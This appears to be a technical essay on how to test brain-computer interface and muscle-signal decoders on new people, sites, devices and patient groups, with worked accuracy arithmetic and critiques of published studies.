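| Covariate shift: the inputs change | P(x) | P(y \| x) | One person produces more faint signals than another, but any given signal means the same for both |
| Label shift: the mix of classes changes | P(y) | P(x \| y) | A wheelchair user turns left in 90% of commands |
| Concept shift: the relation between signal and intention changes | P(y \| x) | Possibly P(x) | The same signal means "left" for one person and "right" for another |

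*Intra- and Inter-subject Variability in EEG-Based Sensorimotor Brain Computer Interface* (Saha and Baumert, 2020) describes the differences between people as covariate shift. Lopes and colleagues add concept shift, and the example of persons A and B from the discussion of alignment shows why it is needed. A trial with a power of 2 at both electrodes resembles a typical right-hand trial for A (2 and 1.5) but is closer to a typical left-hand trial for B (1.5 and 4.5). A and B differ only in signal strength at each electrode, yet the same recorded signal indicates a different intention for each.

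Alignment can remove this particular concept shift because it only involves scale. *SPDIM* (Li, Kawanabe and Kobler, 2024) proves a more general result for a method that recentres each person's covariance matrices. In its model, person j's recording is x = Aⱼz, where z is the activity of the brain's sources and Aⱼ describes how that activity reaches the electrodes. Aⱼ is a stretching that varies between people, followed by a rotation Q that everyone shares. Recentring cancels the stretching, provided everyone performs the movements in the same proportions. The shared Q is a strong assumption, because it rules out the differences in rotation that Euclidean alignment can leave behind.

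The proportions matter because recentring subtracts a person's average. After it, a trial of movement y has features of the form

b_y − Σₖ πⱼ(k) bₖ + noise

where bₖ is the typical feature vector for movement k and πⱼ(k) is the share of person j's trials with that movement. If everyone has the same shares, the subtracted sum is the same for everyone and does no harm. If one person mostly turns left, it moves all of that person's trials relative to the decision boundary. SPDIM estimates a correction for this from the new person's unlabelled trials, and it outperformed earlier alignment methods on public interface and sleep recordings.

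Some differences between people remain after any rescaling. Sannelli and colleagues suggest that the foot signal was absent from their group averages partly because imagining a foot movement strengthens the rhythm in some people and weakens it in others. A decoder trained on one direction of change will misread people who show the other.

In laboratory recordings, differences between people produce covariate and concept shift. They usually produce no label shift, because the researcher sets the number of trials for each movement. Label shift appears when people choose their own commands, and it is most extreme in diagnosis, where all of a person's recordings have the same label.

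### A new person and a new population

All three changes can occur when the decoder is used on a new person, even if the population stays the same. In the two-level model used earlier, each person's distribution Pⱼ is drawn from a population Π. A new person's distribution is another draw, and it may differ from every training person's in its inputs, its mix of classes and its relation between signal and intention. LOSO recreates this situation with each held-out person, so its average includes any loss of performance these differences cause.

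A population change replaces Π itself with another distribution over people, Π′. For a decoder f, the two averages are

A = E[acc(f, P)] with P drawn from Π

A′ = E[acc(f, P)] with P drawn from Π′

LOSO scores come only from people drawn from Π. The same scores could arise whether A′ is 75% or 50%, so a developer can't tell from them which it is. Testing more people from Π narrows the interval around A but gives no information about A′. The guarantees based on exchangeability fail for the same reason.

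The usual vocabulary makes it easy to confuse testing on new people with testing under new conditions. In their survey of cross-subject decoding, Li and colleagues treat each person as a separate "domain" and describe testing on unseen people as a simulation of deployment to a new domain. That is correct if the new person is recruited like the others. But a "domain" can also be a hospital, a headset or a group of patients, and success with new people doesn't imply success with a new domain of those kinds.

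Whether someone belongs to a new population depends on how the laboratory recruited as well as on biology. If a study samples all adults in a city, including people who have had a stroke, a stroke patient is another draw from Π. A healthy 60-year-old falls outside Π if the study recruits only students. Three quarters of the 80 beginners in the screening study were under 30, and none had a neurological disease. Huang and colleagues recruited people aged 20 to 25. *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces* notes that research on who will control an interface well had used people without motor impairments, so nobody knew whether the findings held for people with spinal cord injuries.

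### A worked example with stroke patients

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a decoder averages 78% on healthy people and 60% on stroke patients it has never encountered. Its average then depends on who is in the room:

| Setting | Share of patients | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy volunteers only | 0% | 78% |
| Research pool | 10% | 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 60 = 76.2% |
| Clinic | 50% | 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 60 = 69% |
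| Stroke ward | 100% | 60% |

A developer who runs LOSO on the research pool would report 76.2%. This is a sound estimate for new people recruited in the same way, but it is 7.2 points too high for the clinic and 16.2 points too high for the ward. The decoder's accuracy for each group is the same in all three settings, and only the mix of groups changes.

If the developer knows who the patients are, reweighting repairs the estimate. It replaces the pool's shares with those of the intended setting:

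estimate = q × (mean score of patients) + (1 − q) × (mean score of healthy people)

where q is the share of patients in that setting. Suppose the pool has 100 people, ten of them patients, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Ignoring the dependence between folds, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the original pool, 2.5 for the clinic and 4.7 for the ward. The ward estimate relies on ten people, however many healthy volunteers the study has.

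If the pool contains no patients, the formula has no patient score to weight, and adjusting the scores of healthy people statistically cannot produce one. The developer would have to assume how patients differ, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on that assumption.

Including some patients is not enough if they differ from those on the ward. For example, ten people with mild strokes can't represent people with severe ones. The developer also needs records of the relevant traits, which *Dataset Fragmentation, Cognitive Variability, and Reproducibility Challenges in EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces* reports are documented inconsistently in public data sets. Alignment doesn't replace these records, because it can reduce a statistical difference between people without identifying the cause.

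### Matching the held-out unit to the claim

Saeb and colleagues' rule is that test data should relate to training data in the same way that future data will. When data are grouped at several levels, this means holding out the largest unit that will be new when the system is used, along with everything inside it.

| Claim | Unit to hold out | What may stay in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works for a known user on a later day | Session | The user's earlier sessions |
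| Works for a new user of the same kind, at the same site | Person, with all sessions | Other people at that site |
| Works at a new site | Site, with everyone recorded there | Other sites |
| Works in a population not yet sampled | Population | Other populations |

The precision of an estimate also depends on the number of units at the level the claim is about, such as people or sites. The study of adaptive decoders had 151 people but only two sites. LOSO on the combined data would estimate accuracy for new people in Berlin and Würzburg, because each test person's own site would remain in training. Holding out each city in turn would test accuracy at a new site, but it would give only two scores, too few to conclude much about a third city. Likewise, a decoder that works on a held-out group of stroke patients would still need a separate test on people with spinal cord injuries.

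Real data often mixes the levels. If some people visited two hospitals, holding out one hospital leaves those people in training through their recordings at the other. The developer has to remove them from training to support a claim about new patients at a new hospital, but should keep their earlier recordings if the claim is about existing users who transfer between hospitals.

If one hospital recorded all the patients and another recorded all the healthy people, holding out a hospital also holds out a population. A drop in accuracy could then come from the illness, the headset or the staff, and no split of the data can separate these causes. The developer needs recordings of both groups from each hospital, preferably from several hospitals.

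Similarly, if each person came only once, every LOSO score reflects both the person and the day. The average still applies to a newcomer's first session, but it doesn't show whether someone who scored 80% will score 80% again tomorrow. The two people who returned for more sessions in Huang and colleagues' experiment had sessions both above 80% and below 60%.

The rule also needs a condition about who is excluded before the split. *Brain-computer interface-based robotic end effector system for wrist and hand rehabilitation* reports a trial in which stroke patients were first screened for their ability to operate the interface. LOSO on the people who passed such a screening would correctly hold out one person at a time, but it would estimate accuracy only for future patients who pass the same screening. Excluding people with poor recordings has a similar effect. Kojima and Lotte left out seven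 of 141 people because of excessive noise, which is reasonable for studying brain signals. But a product's users will include such people, so a developer would have to keep them in the test or apply the same exclusion before giving anyone the device.

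## Tests on other laboratories, devices and patients

Even if a developer applies a study's exclusion rules to a product's customers, those customers will use different equipment, in different rooms, with different instructions. External testing measures how much these differences reduce performance. A researcher trains a decoder on one data set and scores it on recordings from another laboratory, device or group of patients. A good external score supports a broader claim than a good LOSO score, but a poor one can be hard to interpret because many conditions usually change at once.

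### What a single data set holds constant

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Dataset Variability Problem in EEG Decoding With Deep Learning*, divide the variation in EEG recordings into a physiological part, which comes from the people, and an environmental part, which comes from the recording conditions. Within one data set the people differ, but the amplifier, electrode cap, sampling rate, filter settings and laboratory usually stay the same. A network can learn to depend on some feature of that set-up, and LOSO won't expose this because the held-out person's recording has the same feature.

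Instructions and recruitment can also be the same for everyone in a data set. In one of the eight data sets that Xu and colleagues compared, 52 people imagined moving their fingers in sequence, while the other data sets used imagined fist clenching. In another, all four subjects were experienced, so LOSO on that data set estimates accuracy only for experienced people.

### Transfer between motor-imagery data sets

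Xu and colleagues trained two networks, EEGNet and a version of ShallowConvNet, to distinguish imagined left-hand from right-hand movement. They first ran LOSO within each of the eight data sets, then trained on everyone in one data set and tested on each of the other seven. To make the recordings compatible, they kept only the three electrodes shared by all eight data sets and gave every recording the same sampling rate and frequency band.

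Both networks scored significantly above chance under LOSO, but most of their scores on other data sets were near chance. The researchers had already removed differences in electrode count and sampling rate, so these can't explain the drop.

They then aligned each person's signals, using a method similar to Euclidean alignment but with a different kind of average. They computed the average only from the trials recorded so far and updated it with each new one, as a live system could. He and Wu had not tested this level of access on its own. Alignment significantly improved the scores on other data sets. On the recordings of the four experienced people, networks trained on six of the other seven data sets now exceeded 70%.

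The seventh had only 480 trials from six people and was a poor training set throughout, so some of the failures to transfer may be due to too little data. Alignment also lowered the LOSO scores on the finger-movement data, by 4 points for one network and 8 for the other.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the networks had overfitted to the recording conditions. The gain from alignment is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that signal strength and the correlations between electrodes differed across data sets. Amplifiers, caps and anatomy affect both, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

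Later work examined which data sets to combine. *Transfer Learning between Motor Imagery Datasets using Deep Learning* (2023) compares 12 data sets as donors, which supply the training data, and as receivers. It reports decent scores with a very simple method. The pretrained model MIRepNet relies on the same idea.

External tests are still rare. In *Cross-variability decoding for motor imagery EEG signals* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 80 studies from 2020 to 2025 that used public data. Four tested transfer between data sets, while 46 looked only at transfer between people. The reviewers also found that 83% of studies used more than two data sets, which they take as better evidence of generalisation. Using several data sets does give better evidence that a training method works in several laboratories, but a researcher who runs LOSO separately on each one does not test any decoder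 outside the laboratory that supplied its training data.

### From 64 electrodes to a wearable cap

In *A Robust Multi-Branch CNN-LSTM Architecture for Cross-Subject Motor Imagery Classification*, Zini, Bidone and Napoletano (2026) trained a network to distinguish imagined left-hand movement, imagined right-hand movement and rest. It reached 74.9% under LOSO on a large public data set from the PhysioNet archive. A version trained on PhysioNet scored 64.6%, without any adjustment, on recordings the researchers made with a wearable device. Fine-tuning on the first 20% of each session raised the score to 81.4% on the remainder.

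These figures seem to show that new equipment costs ten points and that a short calibration more than recovers them. But the two tests differ in much more than the people:

| | PhysioNet LOSO test | Wearable test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People tested | 103 | 5 from a university community, two sessions each |
| Electrodes | 64 | 32 |
| People in the training data | 102 | 109 |
| Filter for mains interference | 60 Hz | 50 Hz, plus a 0.5–40 Hz band-pass filter |
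| Rest periods | Class mix not reported | Two 4-second windows from each pause between trials |

The wearable test also used a different network, which Zini and colleagues had retrained on 32 of the PhysioNet electrodes. They don't give its LOSO score, so some of the ten points could come from having half as many electrodes. They also scaled the new signals using averages from PhysioNet, without aligning them to each person, so any overall difference between the amplifiers would have remained in the network's input.

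The definition of rest matters more than any of this. Every pause supplied two rest windows, even the pauses around movements that the three-class test left out. The paper doesn't report the resulting class counts, but judging by the scores, each session probably had six repetitions of each of four movements. That would give 24 pauses and 48 rest windows, against 12 left-hand and right-hand trials in total, so rest would make up 80% of the three-class data.

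A decoder that always predicted "rest" would then score very well. Fine-tuning uses the first 20% of events, leaving 48 for testing. If 39 of those are rest, this decoder scores 39/48, or 81.25%, which is exactly what the fine-tuned network scored in eight of the ten sessions. With both-hands imagery added as a fourth class, the same 39 rest windows would give the decoder 39/53, or 73.58%, which was the network's score in nine of ten sessions. With five classes, they would give it 39/58, or 67.24%, the network's score in eight of ten.

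Different people's brain signals would be unlikely to produce identical scores so often, so fine-tuning almost certainly taught the network to answer "rest" nearly every time. By the same arithmetic, the fine-tuning data for the three-class task contained only about three imagined hand movements, too few for the network to learn much else. The 16.8-point gain is then an effect of label shift, the change in the mix of classes, and does not measure how well the network adapted to a person's signals.

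The 64.6% is hard to interpret for the same reason. The unadjusted network could have reached it by recognising 80% of the rest windows and none of the movements, or 56% of the rest windows and every movement. A wheelchair using the first decoder would never move correctly, while one using the second would often move when the user was resting. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, would be about 27% for the first and 85% for the second.

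Zini and colleagues conclude that the network transfers robustly to different hardware, but their scores neither support nor refute this. A fair comparison would need the LOSO score of the 32-electrode network and the accuracy for each class in both data sets. Even then, data from five people would give only a rough estimate of how well the network works for users of the wearable device.

### Held-out patients after training on other patients

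Some studies of stroke patients train the decoder on other stroke patients, so only the person is new. Others train it on healthy people, so the test patient also comes from a new population.

In *PA-TCNet*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used LOSO on two public data sets of stroke patients imagining left-hand or right-hand movement, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their network reached 66.6% on 24 patients from a Beijing hospital and 72.8% on 15 patients from the other data set.

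The network used the held-out patient's unlabelled trials. After training on the other patients, it predicted labels for the new patient's trials. It kept a prediction only if the confidence was high and the signals over the motor cortex resembled the other patients' average for that movement. It then trained on the predictions it had kept, treating them as correct labels. Without this step, the scores were 63.9% and 64.4%, which are better estimates of performance on a patient's first trials.

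The selection of patients probably raised the results somewhat. The hospital had recorded 50 patients, and the researchers kept 24 who were right-handed, had had only one stroke, and met limits on severity and time since the stroke. Among the 24, those with milder strokes averaged 67.5% and the others 64.3%, so including severe cases might well have lowered the average. The researchers set the criteria without looking at the decoder's accuracy, so the selection isn't leakage, but the average applies only to patients who meet those criteria.

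The researchers also varied several of the network's settings and found that the best length for the first stage of training was 25 passes through the data on one data set and 10 on the other. The main results use those values, and the paper describes no separate validation patients.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied two groups of patients but never trained a network on one group and tested it on the other. They list tests across hospitals and devices as future work.

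### Patients after training on healthy people

Nagarajan, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring a deep learning model from healthy subjects to stroke patients*, ran both kinds of test with the same 71 patients, network (DeepConvNet) and test trials. Each patient either rested or imagined moving the hand affected by the stroke. The healthy training subjects were 54 people from the OpenBMI data set. The affected hand was the left for 40 patients and the right for 31, so the researchers swapped the left and right electrodes in the training data where necessary.

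Half of each patient's trials were reserved for testing. The other half, 78 or 79 trials, served as calibration data in some runs. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | No data from the patient | With the patient's calibration data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 other patients (LOSO) | 55.9 | 71.8 |
| 54 healthy people | 53.0 | 71.2 |
| None, same network | – | 63.5 |
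| None, filter-bank CSP with LDA | – | 65.6 |

Without calibration, a decoder trained on healthy people was significantly less accurate than one trained on other patients, but only by 2.9 points. The decoder trained on other patients was itself only 5.9 points above chance, which left little room for a larger gap, so the small difference doesn't show that the change of population hardly matters.

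The gap can't be attributed to stroke alone either. The healthy people wore a different cap, and their rest periods came from the blank screen after each trial, while the patients had separate rest trials. The healthy people also supplied about four times as many training trials, which should have helped. Isolating the effect of stroke would require recordings of both groups from one laboratory, with equal amounts of training data from each.

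Individual results are more informative than the average. For patient 8, the decoder trained on healthy people classified only 24.4% of 78 trials correctly, which is far too low to be bad luck. It had picked up a real difference between imagery and rest but tended to give the opposite answer, which is concept shift. After calibration, it scored 91.0% on the same trials. The decoder trained on other patients scored 53.8% for patient 8, so it had missed the signal rather than reversed it.

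Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that models trained on healthy people may make models trained on other patients unnecessary. Their results support this only when the patient can supply labelled calibration data. With that data, a network first trained on healthy people scored 7.6 points higher than the same network trained on the patient alone. Without calibration, neither group's data produced a useful decoder. The researchers applied no alignment, so a better method might do more with the same recordings. But *EEG-based movement decoding in motor-impaired patients* attributes the difficulty to differences in both brain function and movement behaviour, which alignment might not remove.

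Changing the task may help more. In *Exoskeleton-guided passive movement elicits standardized EEG patterns for generalizable BCIs*, an exoskeleton moves the patient's limb, so patients can't differ in how they imagine the movement. EEGNet distinguished the affected side from the unaffected side with up to 84.2% accuracy, and the researchers think passive movement produces more consistent signals across people. However, detecting passive movement is a different problem from detecting a person's intention to move.

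### Predicting drug response across five clinical trials

The data sets in these EEG studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why transfer fails. Clinical trials standardise much more. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, all funded by the same company. Every patient had the same diagnosis under the same manual, and every trial compared a drug with a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale.

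The researchers tried to predict whether a patient would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks. They used 217 facts recorded at the start, such as age, psychiatric history, symptoms and blood tests, and had outcomes for 1,513 patients. Their main model was a regression with a penalty on the size of its weights, and they registered the design in advance. They tested the model in four ways, measuring balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

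| Test | Mean | Range | Results above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patients used for training | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

The paper's summary contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance performance outside it, but the high figure, 72%, comes from testing on the training patients. Most of the 18-point fall to 54% is therefore ordinary overfitting, which cross-validation had already exposed. Testing on held-out patients did not predict the further drop from 60 to 54%, which is only six points but more than half of the models' accuracy above chance.

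Even the 60% is probably a little too high, because Chekroud and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the best of 400 combinations of penalty settings, then reported its average over the same held-out patients. Nested cross-validation would have avoided this bias and might have shown a smaller drop.

Individual results are also imprecise. The trial of older adults had 99 patients, of whom 24 reached remission, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±11 points. In the largest trial, with 481 patients, the interval is about ±5 points. Comparing any two trials can't reliably distinguish 54% from 60%, so the case for a drop depends on the averages. It is supported by the fact that the pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement and with a random forest, which can capture more complex relationships.

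Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may differ too much between trials. The trials may not have collected enough information, or the right information, such as patients' social circumstances. Outcomes may depend on features of the trial itself, such as how it recruits and treats patients. Those features are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effect, just as a decoder trained in one laboratory can't learn the effect of changing the amplifier.

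The first explanation is also a possible objection to the whole comparison. One trial enrolled teenagers, one older adults, one adults in their first episode of illness, and two adults with chronic schizophrenia. Remission rates ranged from 24 to 47%. Holding out the teenagers' trial leaves no teenagers in the training data, so perhaps nobody should have expected the model to work for them.

The objection is partly right. Leaving out one of these trials often means testing on a different population as well as a different trial, so the 54% isn't an estimate for a new trial of patients like those already studied. The three pairs of trials that scored above chance were also all adult trials, which fits the objection, although this pattern did not hold consistently for other definitions of improvement.

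The two trials of chronic patients are the best test of the objection. They had 430 and 481 patients, remission rates of 30.0% and 31.8%, and almost identical average symptom scores at the start. If differences between patient groups fully explained the poor transfer, a model trained on one of these trials should have predicted outcomes in the other almost as well. Chekroud and colleagues found little evidence of transfer even between the most similar trials. This weakens the objection but, given the sampling error, does not rule it out.

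If the objection is right and the trials were too different for a model to transfer between them, a developer has even less reason to expect a model to transfer from a trial to an ordinary clinic, because clinics vary more than these trials in their patients, staff and record-keeping. Within-trial scores are therefore still poor evidence of how a model will perform in clinics. The objection does limit how far the result extends. All five models started with a weak signal, and their failure doesn't show that a model with 90% accuracy on held-out patients would fall to chance elsewhere.

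Chekroud and colleagues suggest a more modest alternative, in which large health-care providers train a model on their own patients, test it on later patients from the same population, and use it only in that population. This doesn't show whether the model would work elsewhere, but it tests the model on the kind of patients who will receive its predictions.

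## Live tests with people who have never used the decoder

A brain-computer interface affects its own input because users see the decoder's output and react to it, whereas a model that predicts drug response doesn't change the patient's blood tests. A closed-loop test includes users' reactions, so its result can be better or worse than a score on recordings would suggest.

### How users change the signal

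In the earlier notation, an offline test estimates the average of acc(f, Pⱼ), where Pⱼ describes person j's trials and does not depend on the decoder f. In live use, the trials depend on the decoder and on how long the person has used it, so the target becomes the average of

acc(f, Pⱼ(f, t))

where t is the time person j has spent with decoder f. A recording captures only one such condition, either no feedback at all or feedback from whatever decoder the laboratory was running that day.

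Users can compensate for some errors. If a cursor always drifts slightly to the left, they learn to aim further right, while an offline test counts the drift as an error throughout. They may also discover a way of imagining the movement that the decoder detects more reliably. But feedback can also make performance worse. Someone who keeps seeing wrong answers may change strategy and produce signals even less like the training data. This may be why some of the beginners screened by Sannelli and colleagues did badly only once live feedback began.

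Live decoders also have less time. An offline decoder can use a whole trial of several seconds, while a live decoder has to move a cursor during the trial. Wimpff, Zerfowski and Yang (2025), in *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces*, adapted neural networks to decode one-second windows 16 times a second, which leaves 62.5 milliseconds for each prediction. They tested these networks, including ones trained on other people, on motor-imagery recordings from 133 people. Some recordings came from live sessions, but the users in those sessions were watching the output of a different decoder, CSP with LDA fitted to their own data. The test therefore covers the time limit but not how people would react to the new decoder.

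### A wristband that reads muscle signals

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025, *Nature*) describes decoders trained on up to thousands of people and tested live on new users. The team, at Meta's Reality Labs, built a wristband that records surface electromyography (EMG), the electrical activity of muscles, through 16 channels.

Muscles amplify the nerve signals that drive them, so EMG stands out from the noise far better than EEG does. The user's job is also easier, because wristband users make real movements, which a coach can watch and correct and a camera can measure, while nobody can see whether a person is imagining a hand movement properly. The wristband's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what motor imagery can achieve, but the researchers tested the same kind of claim, that a decoder works for a new person without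 labelled data from that person.

*Electromyographic typing gesture classification dataset for neurotechnological human-machine interfaces* reports that simple models identified the key presses of 19 people from their muscle signals fairly accurately within a session, but much less accurately on another day or for another person.

Kaifosh and Reardon studied 100 people who had each recorded at least five sessions of hand gestures. For each person, they trained a small network on two, three or four sessions, then tested it on that person's remaining session and on the other people. For 98% of participants, their own network performed better than the other 99. If it made no difference whose data a network was trained on, that would happen about 1% of the time. Adding sessions made a network much better for the person who supplied them but only slightly better for anyone else.

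The researchers then checked whether people fell into types, which would let a developer train one decoder per type and match each newcomer to the right one. They calculated how well each network worked for every other person and plotted the results so that similar people would appear close together. They saw no obvious clusters. They also found no one whose network worked well for others, and no one for whom other people's networks always worked well. With 100 people, the plot could easily miss a rare type, since a group making up 1% of the population would contribute about one person.

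### Training on many people

They therefore trained one generic decoder per task on data from many people. For the wrist task, 162 people bent their wrists to move a cursor. For the gesture task, 4,900 people performed pinches, thumb taps and thumb swipes. For handwriting, 6,627 people held their fingers together as if gripping a pen and wrote the text they were shown.

The researchers used different people for training, validation and the final offline test. The three test groups had 22, 100 and 50 people.

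For the held-out people, accuracy was above 90% for gestures and handwriting, and the average error in wrist speed was below 13 degrees per second. The gesture score leaves out prompts for which the decoder detected nothing, because the person might not have made the gesture. It therefore measures how often a detected gesture was correct, so a decoder that missed many gestures could still score well.

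### Seventeen, 24 and 20 newcomers

The team ran the live tests with people who had no experience of the task, most of whom had never used EMG. Each person completed a practice block and two evaluation blocks. The table gives medians across people, with the practice block first.

| Task | Newcomers | Practice | Evaluation | Comparison without the EMG decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a cursor to a target with the wrist | 17 | 1.99 seconds per target | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a trackpad |
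| Steer a character through a grid with gestures | 24 | 0.72 gestures per second | 0.88 gestures per second | 1.45 with a game controller |
| Write five-word phrases by hand | 20 | 16.8 words per minute | 20.9 words per minute | 25.1 writing on a surface without a pen |

Kaifosh and Reardon also express the wrist result as 0.66 targets per second. Neither figure includes the half second that the cursor had to stay on each target. Including it would lower the rate to about 0.5 targets per second. The handwriting speed includes time spent correcting mistakes but not time spent reading the prompt or submitting the answer.

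Every participant completed every trial, and performance on all three tasks improved after practice. In the wrist task, nearly all of the improvement came between the practice block and the first evaluation block. In the gesture task, people became faster but not more accurate. The first detected gesture was correct for 92 to 94% of prompts in all three blocks.

Some of this improvement probably came from familiarity with the game. People who played it with an ordinary controller also did best in their last block, although they had no new decoder to learn. The experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of learning to produce signals the decoder reads well.

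Coaching also helped. During practice, supervisors corrected about 20 to 25% of people on the wrist and gesture tasks, for example by telling them to swipe faster. They told about 80% of the handwriting group to write faster and more smoothly, because the decoder did not always detect letters written slowly and deliberately. During the evaluation blocks, they coached only people who got stuck, a minority on the gesture and handwriting tasks. Wrist users also learned to flick the wrist quickly whenever the cursor drifted, which usually fixed the problem but can't be included in an offline score.

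Kaifosh and Reardon describe all three decoders as working without calibration. However, users of the wrist decoder first made rapid movements so that the software could scale the cursor's speed to their range, and three of the 17 had to repeat this step. The scaling used data from the new person, though it required no retraining and probably took little time.

The earlier rule for tests with no failures applies directly here, because every newcomer on a task used the same fixed decoder. None of the 24 people who tried the gesture task failed, so if they were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 12% of the population would be unable to complete it. For the wrist task, with 17 people, the limit is about 16%. Both figures apply to people recruited the same way and working with a coach nearby. The training participants were able-bodied, and Kaifosh and Reardon say it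 is unclear whether the decoders would work for patients, although they consider early work promising.

### Personal data after thousands of strangers

The team also measured how much a person's own data improved the handwriting decoder. For each of 40 people from the offline test group, they retrained the generic decoder on up to 20 minutes of that person's writing and tested it on three of that person's other sessions. With a generic decoder trained on 6,400 people, 20 minutes of personal data reduced the median character error rate by 16%. This is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 10% would fall to 8.4%.

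For the largest decoder, the median individual improvement was smaller than that, at 8.35%, and 88% of people improved. The gains were largest for people for whom the generic decoder worked poorly, while some who already had low error rates got slightly worse results. Retraining on 20 minutes of someone else's data helped in only 7% of pairings and usually made the decoder worse.

Personal data reduced errors less when the generic decoder had already learned from many people, and so did more data from strangers. For a decoder trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of data from the new user reduced errors as much as 14,000 more minutes from strangers. For one trained on 200 people, about one minute from the new user did as much as those 14,000 minutes. All of these tests used recordings, so the 16% does not show how much faster or more accurately anyone would write in live use.

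### How error falls with more training participants

LOSO on N people estimates only one point on a learning curve, A(N − 1). Kaifosh and Reardon measured more of the curve by training decoders on groups of increasing size and testing them all on the same held-out people. They then fitted an equation of a kind that researchers also use for large language models:

error = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of training participants in hundreds, and D is the number of adjustable weights in millions. The constant e is the error that would remain with unlimited training participants and a network of unlimited size.

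| Task and error measure | Constant | Participant term | Network-size term | Training participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwriting, % of characters | 2.1 | 26.1 N^(−0.36) | 3.6 D^(−4.04) | 25 to 6,527 |
| Gestures, % of detected gestures | 3.5 | 11.4 N^(−0.34) | 1.8 D^(−0.17) | 40 to 4,800 |
| Wrist, degrees per second | 0.0 | 10.3 N^(−0.04) | 0.02 D^(−0.7) | 20 to 130 |

For gestures, multiplying the number of people by k multiplies the participant term by k^(−0.34). Halving it therefore requires

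k = 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7

or nearly eight times as many people. With 4,800 people, N is 48 and the participant term is about 3.1 percentage points. Cutting that to 1.5 would take about 37,000 people. The total error of the largest network would fall only from 7.9 to 6.3%, because the other two terms would stay the same. For handwriting, halving the participant term takes about 6.9 times as many people.

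The wrist curve is almost flat. Going from 20 to 130 people reduces its participant term by about 7%. Halving the term would take about 34 million (2²⁵) times as many people, though that number shouldn't be taken literally because the researchers tried only a narrow range of group sizes for this task.

A constant above zero means recruiting more people can't remove all errors by itself. According to the fit, the gesture decoder would still get 3.5% wrong with unlimited people and an unlimited network. With unlimited people and the largest network tested, it would get about 4.8% wrong. Reducing the error further might take a better sensor, gestures that are easier to tell apart, or data from the individual user.

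Part of the floor may also come from people not following the prompt. When the researchers inspected some of the handwriting on a touch surface, they judged that people had written about 98% of the characters successfully. The remaining 2% is close to the fitted constant of 2.1%. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the handwriting decoder's true floor is lower than that constant.

The constants are also extrapolations. A higher floor with a steeper curve can fit the same points almost as well, and the wrist constant of 0.0 surely doesn't mean perfect decoding is possible. N counts people recruited in the same way as the test group. The equation has no term for a change of population, so it can't predict how many more able-bodied people, if any, would make the decoder work for someone with a weak or paralysed hand.

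### Newcomers to motor imagery

Motor imagery has no comparable live study with thousands of training participants. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin trained a decoder on only one experienced user. The work appears in Kumar, Alawieh and colleagues (2024), *Transfer learning promotes acquisition of individual BCI skills*, and in Kumar's doctoral thesis, whose abstract is in CNBI Lab's *Satyam Kumar Successfully Defended his PhD Thesis* (2024).

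Eighteen healthy newcomers used the expert's decoder over five days without first recording calibration data. They moved a bar on a screen with continuous feedback and played a car-racing game, in which they could only steer left or right, according to Freethink's *"Universal" BCI lets anyone play games with their minds*. The decoder adjusted itself to each person's signals during use. Performance on both tasks improved over the five days, and the signal features that gave users control changed from the expert's pattern to one specific to each person.

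Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the wristband result, where no one person's network worked well for everyone else. The wristband networks stayed fixed and had to distinguish nine gesture events in existing recordings. In Austin, the decoder adapted, the users could learn and there were only two choices. The user and the adapting decoder did better together, but the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. The change in people's signal patterns suggests that the users were learning too.

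The group also tried the expert's decoder on two stroke patients, and CNBI Lab reports that it gave them appropriate feedback early in training. This tests transfer from an able-bodied expert to patients, but two people are too few to estimate how often it would work.

Using someone else's decoder may also let beginners start learning at once. Liu, Kumar and colleagues, in *On Transfer Learning for Naive Brain Computer Interface Users*, note that beginners get no feedback during an ordinary calibration, so they may produce confusing signals, and a decoder fitted to those signals will give them poor feedback.

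The researchers' own evidence for skipping calibration comes from recordings of 18 newcomers imagining left-hand or right-hand movement. Their best network reached a kappa of 0.19 with a person's own calibration data and 0.18 under LOSO. With two equally common classes, both are about 59% correct on one-second windows. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of training, but this is weak support for replacing calibration, because a decoder can match one that is barely above chance without being useful.

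### When the user and the decoder both learn

*Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) calls this situation a two-learner problem, because the user and the decoder each adapt to the other. Updating the decoder can help the user gain control, but keeping it somewhat stable helps the user learn. If the same mental strategy moves the cursor differently every few minutes, the user will have trouble telling what works.

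Learning curves from such studies need careful interpretation for the same reason. *A continuous pursuit dataset for online deep learning-based EEG brain-computer interface* describes live experiments in which 28 people used brain signals to make a cursor follow a moving target. In the first of two groups of 14, the researchers retrained each participant's neural networks after every session on all the data they had from that person. According to Medical Xpress (2024), both networks tested improved over seven sessions and outperformed a traditional decoder by the last. By then the networks had more data from each user and the users had more practice, so the curve doesn't show how well a decoder trained only on other people's data would work for a new user. The comparison with the traditional decoder suggests that practice doesn't fully explain the improvement, since the same people used both.

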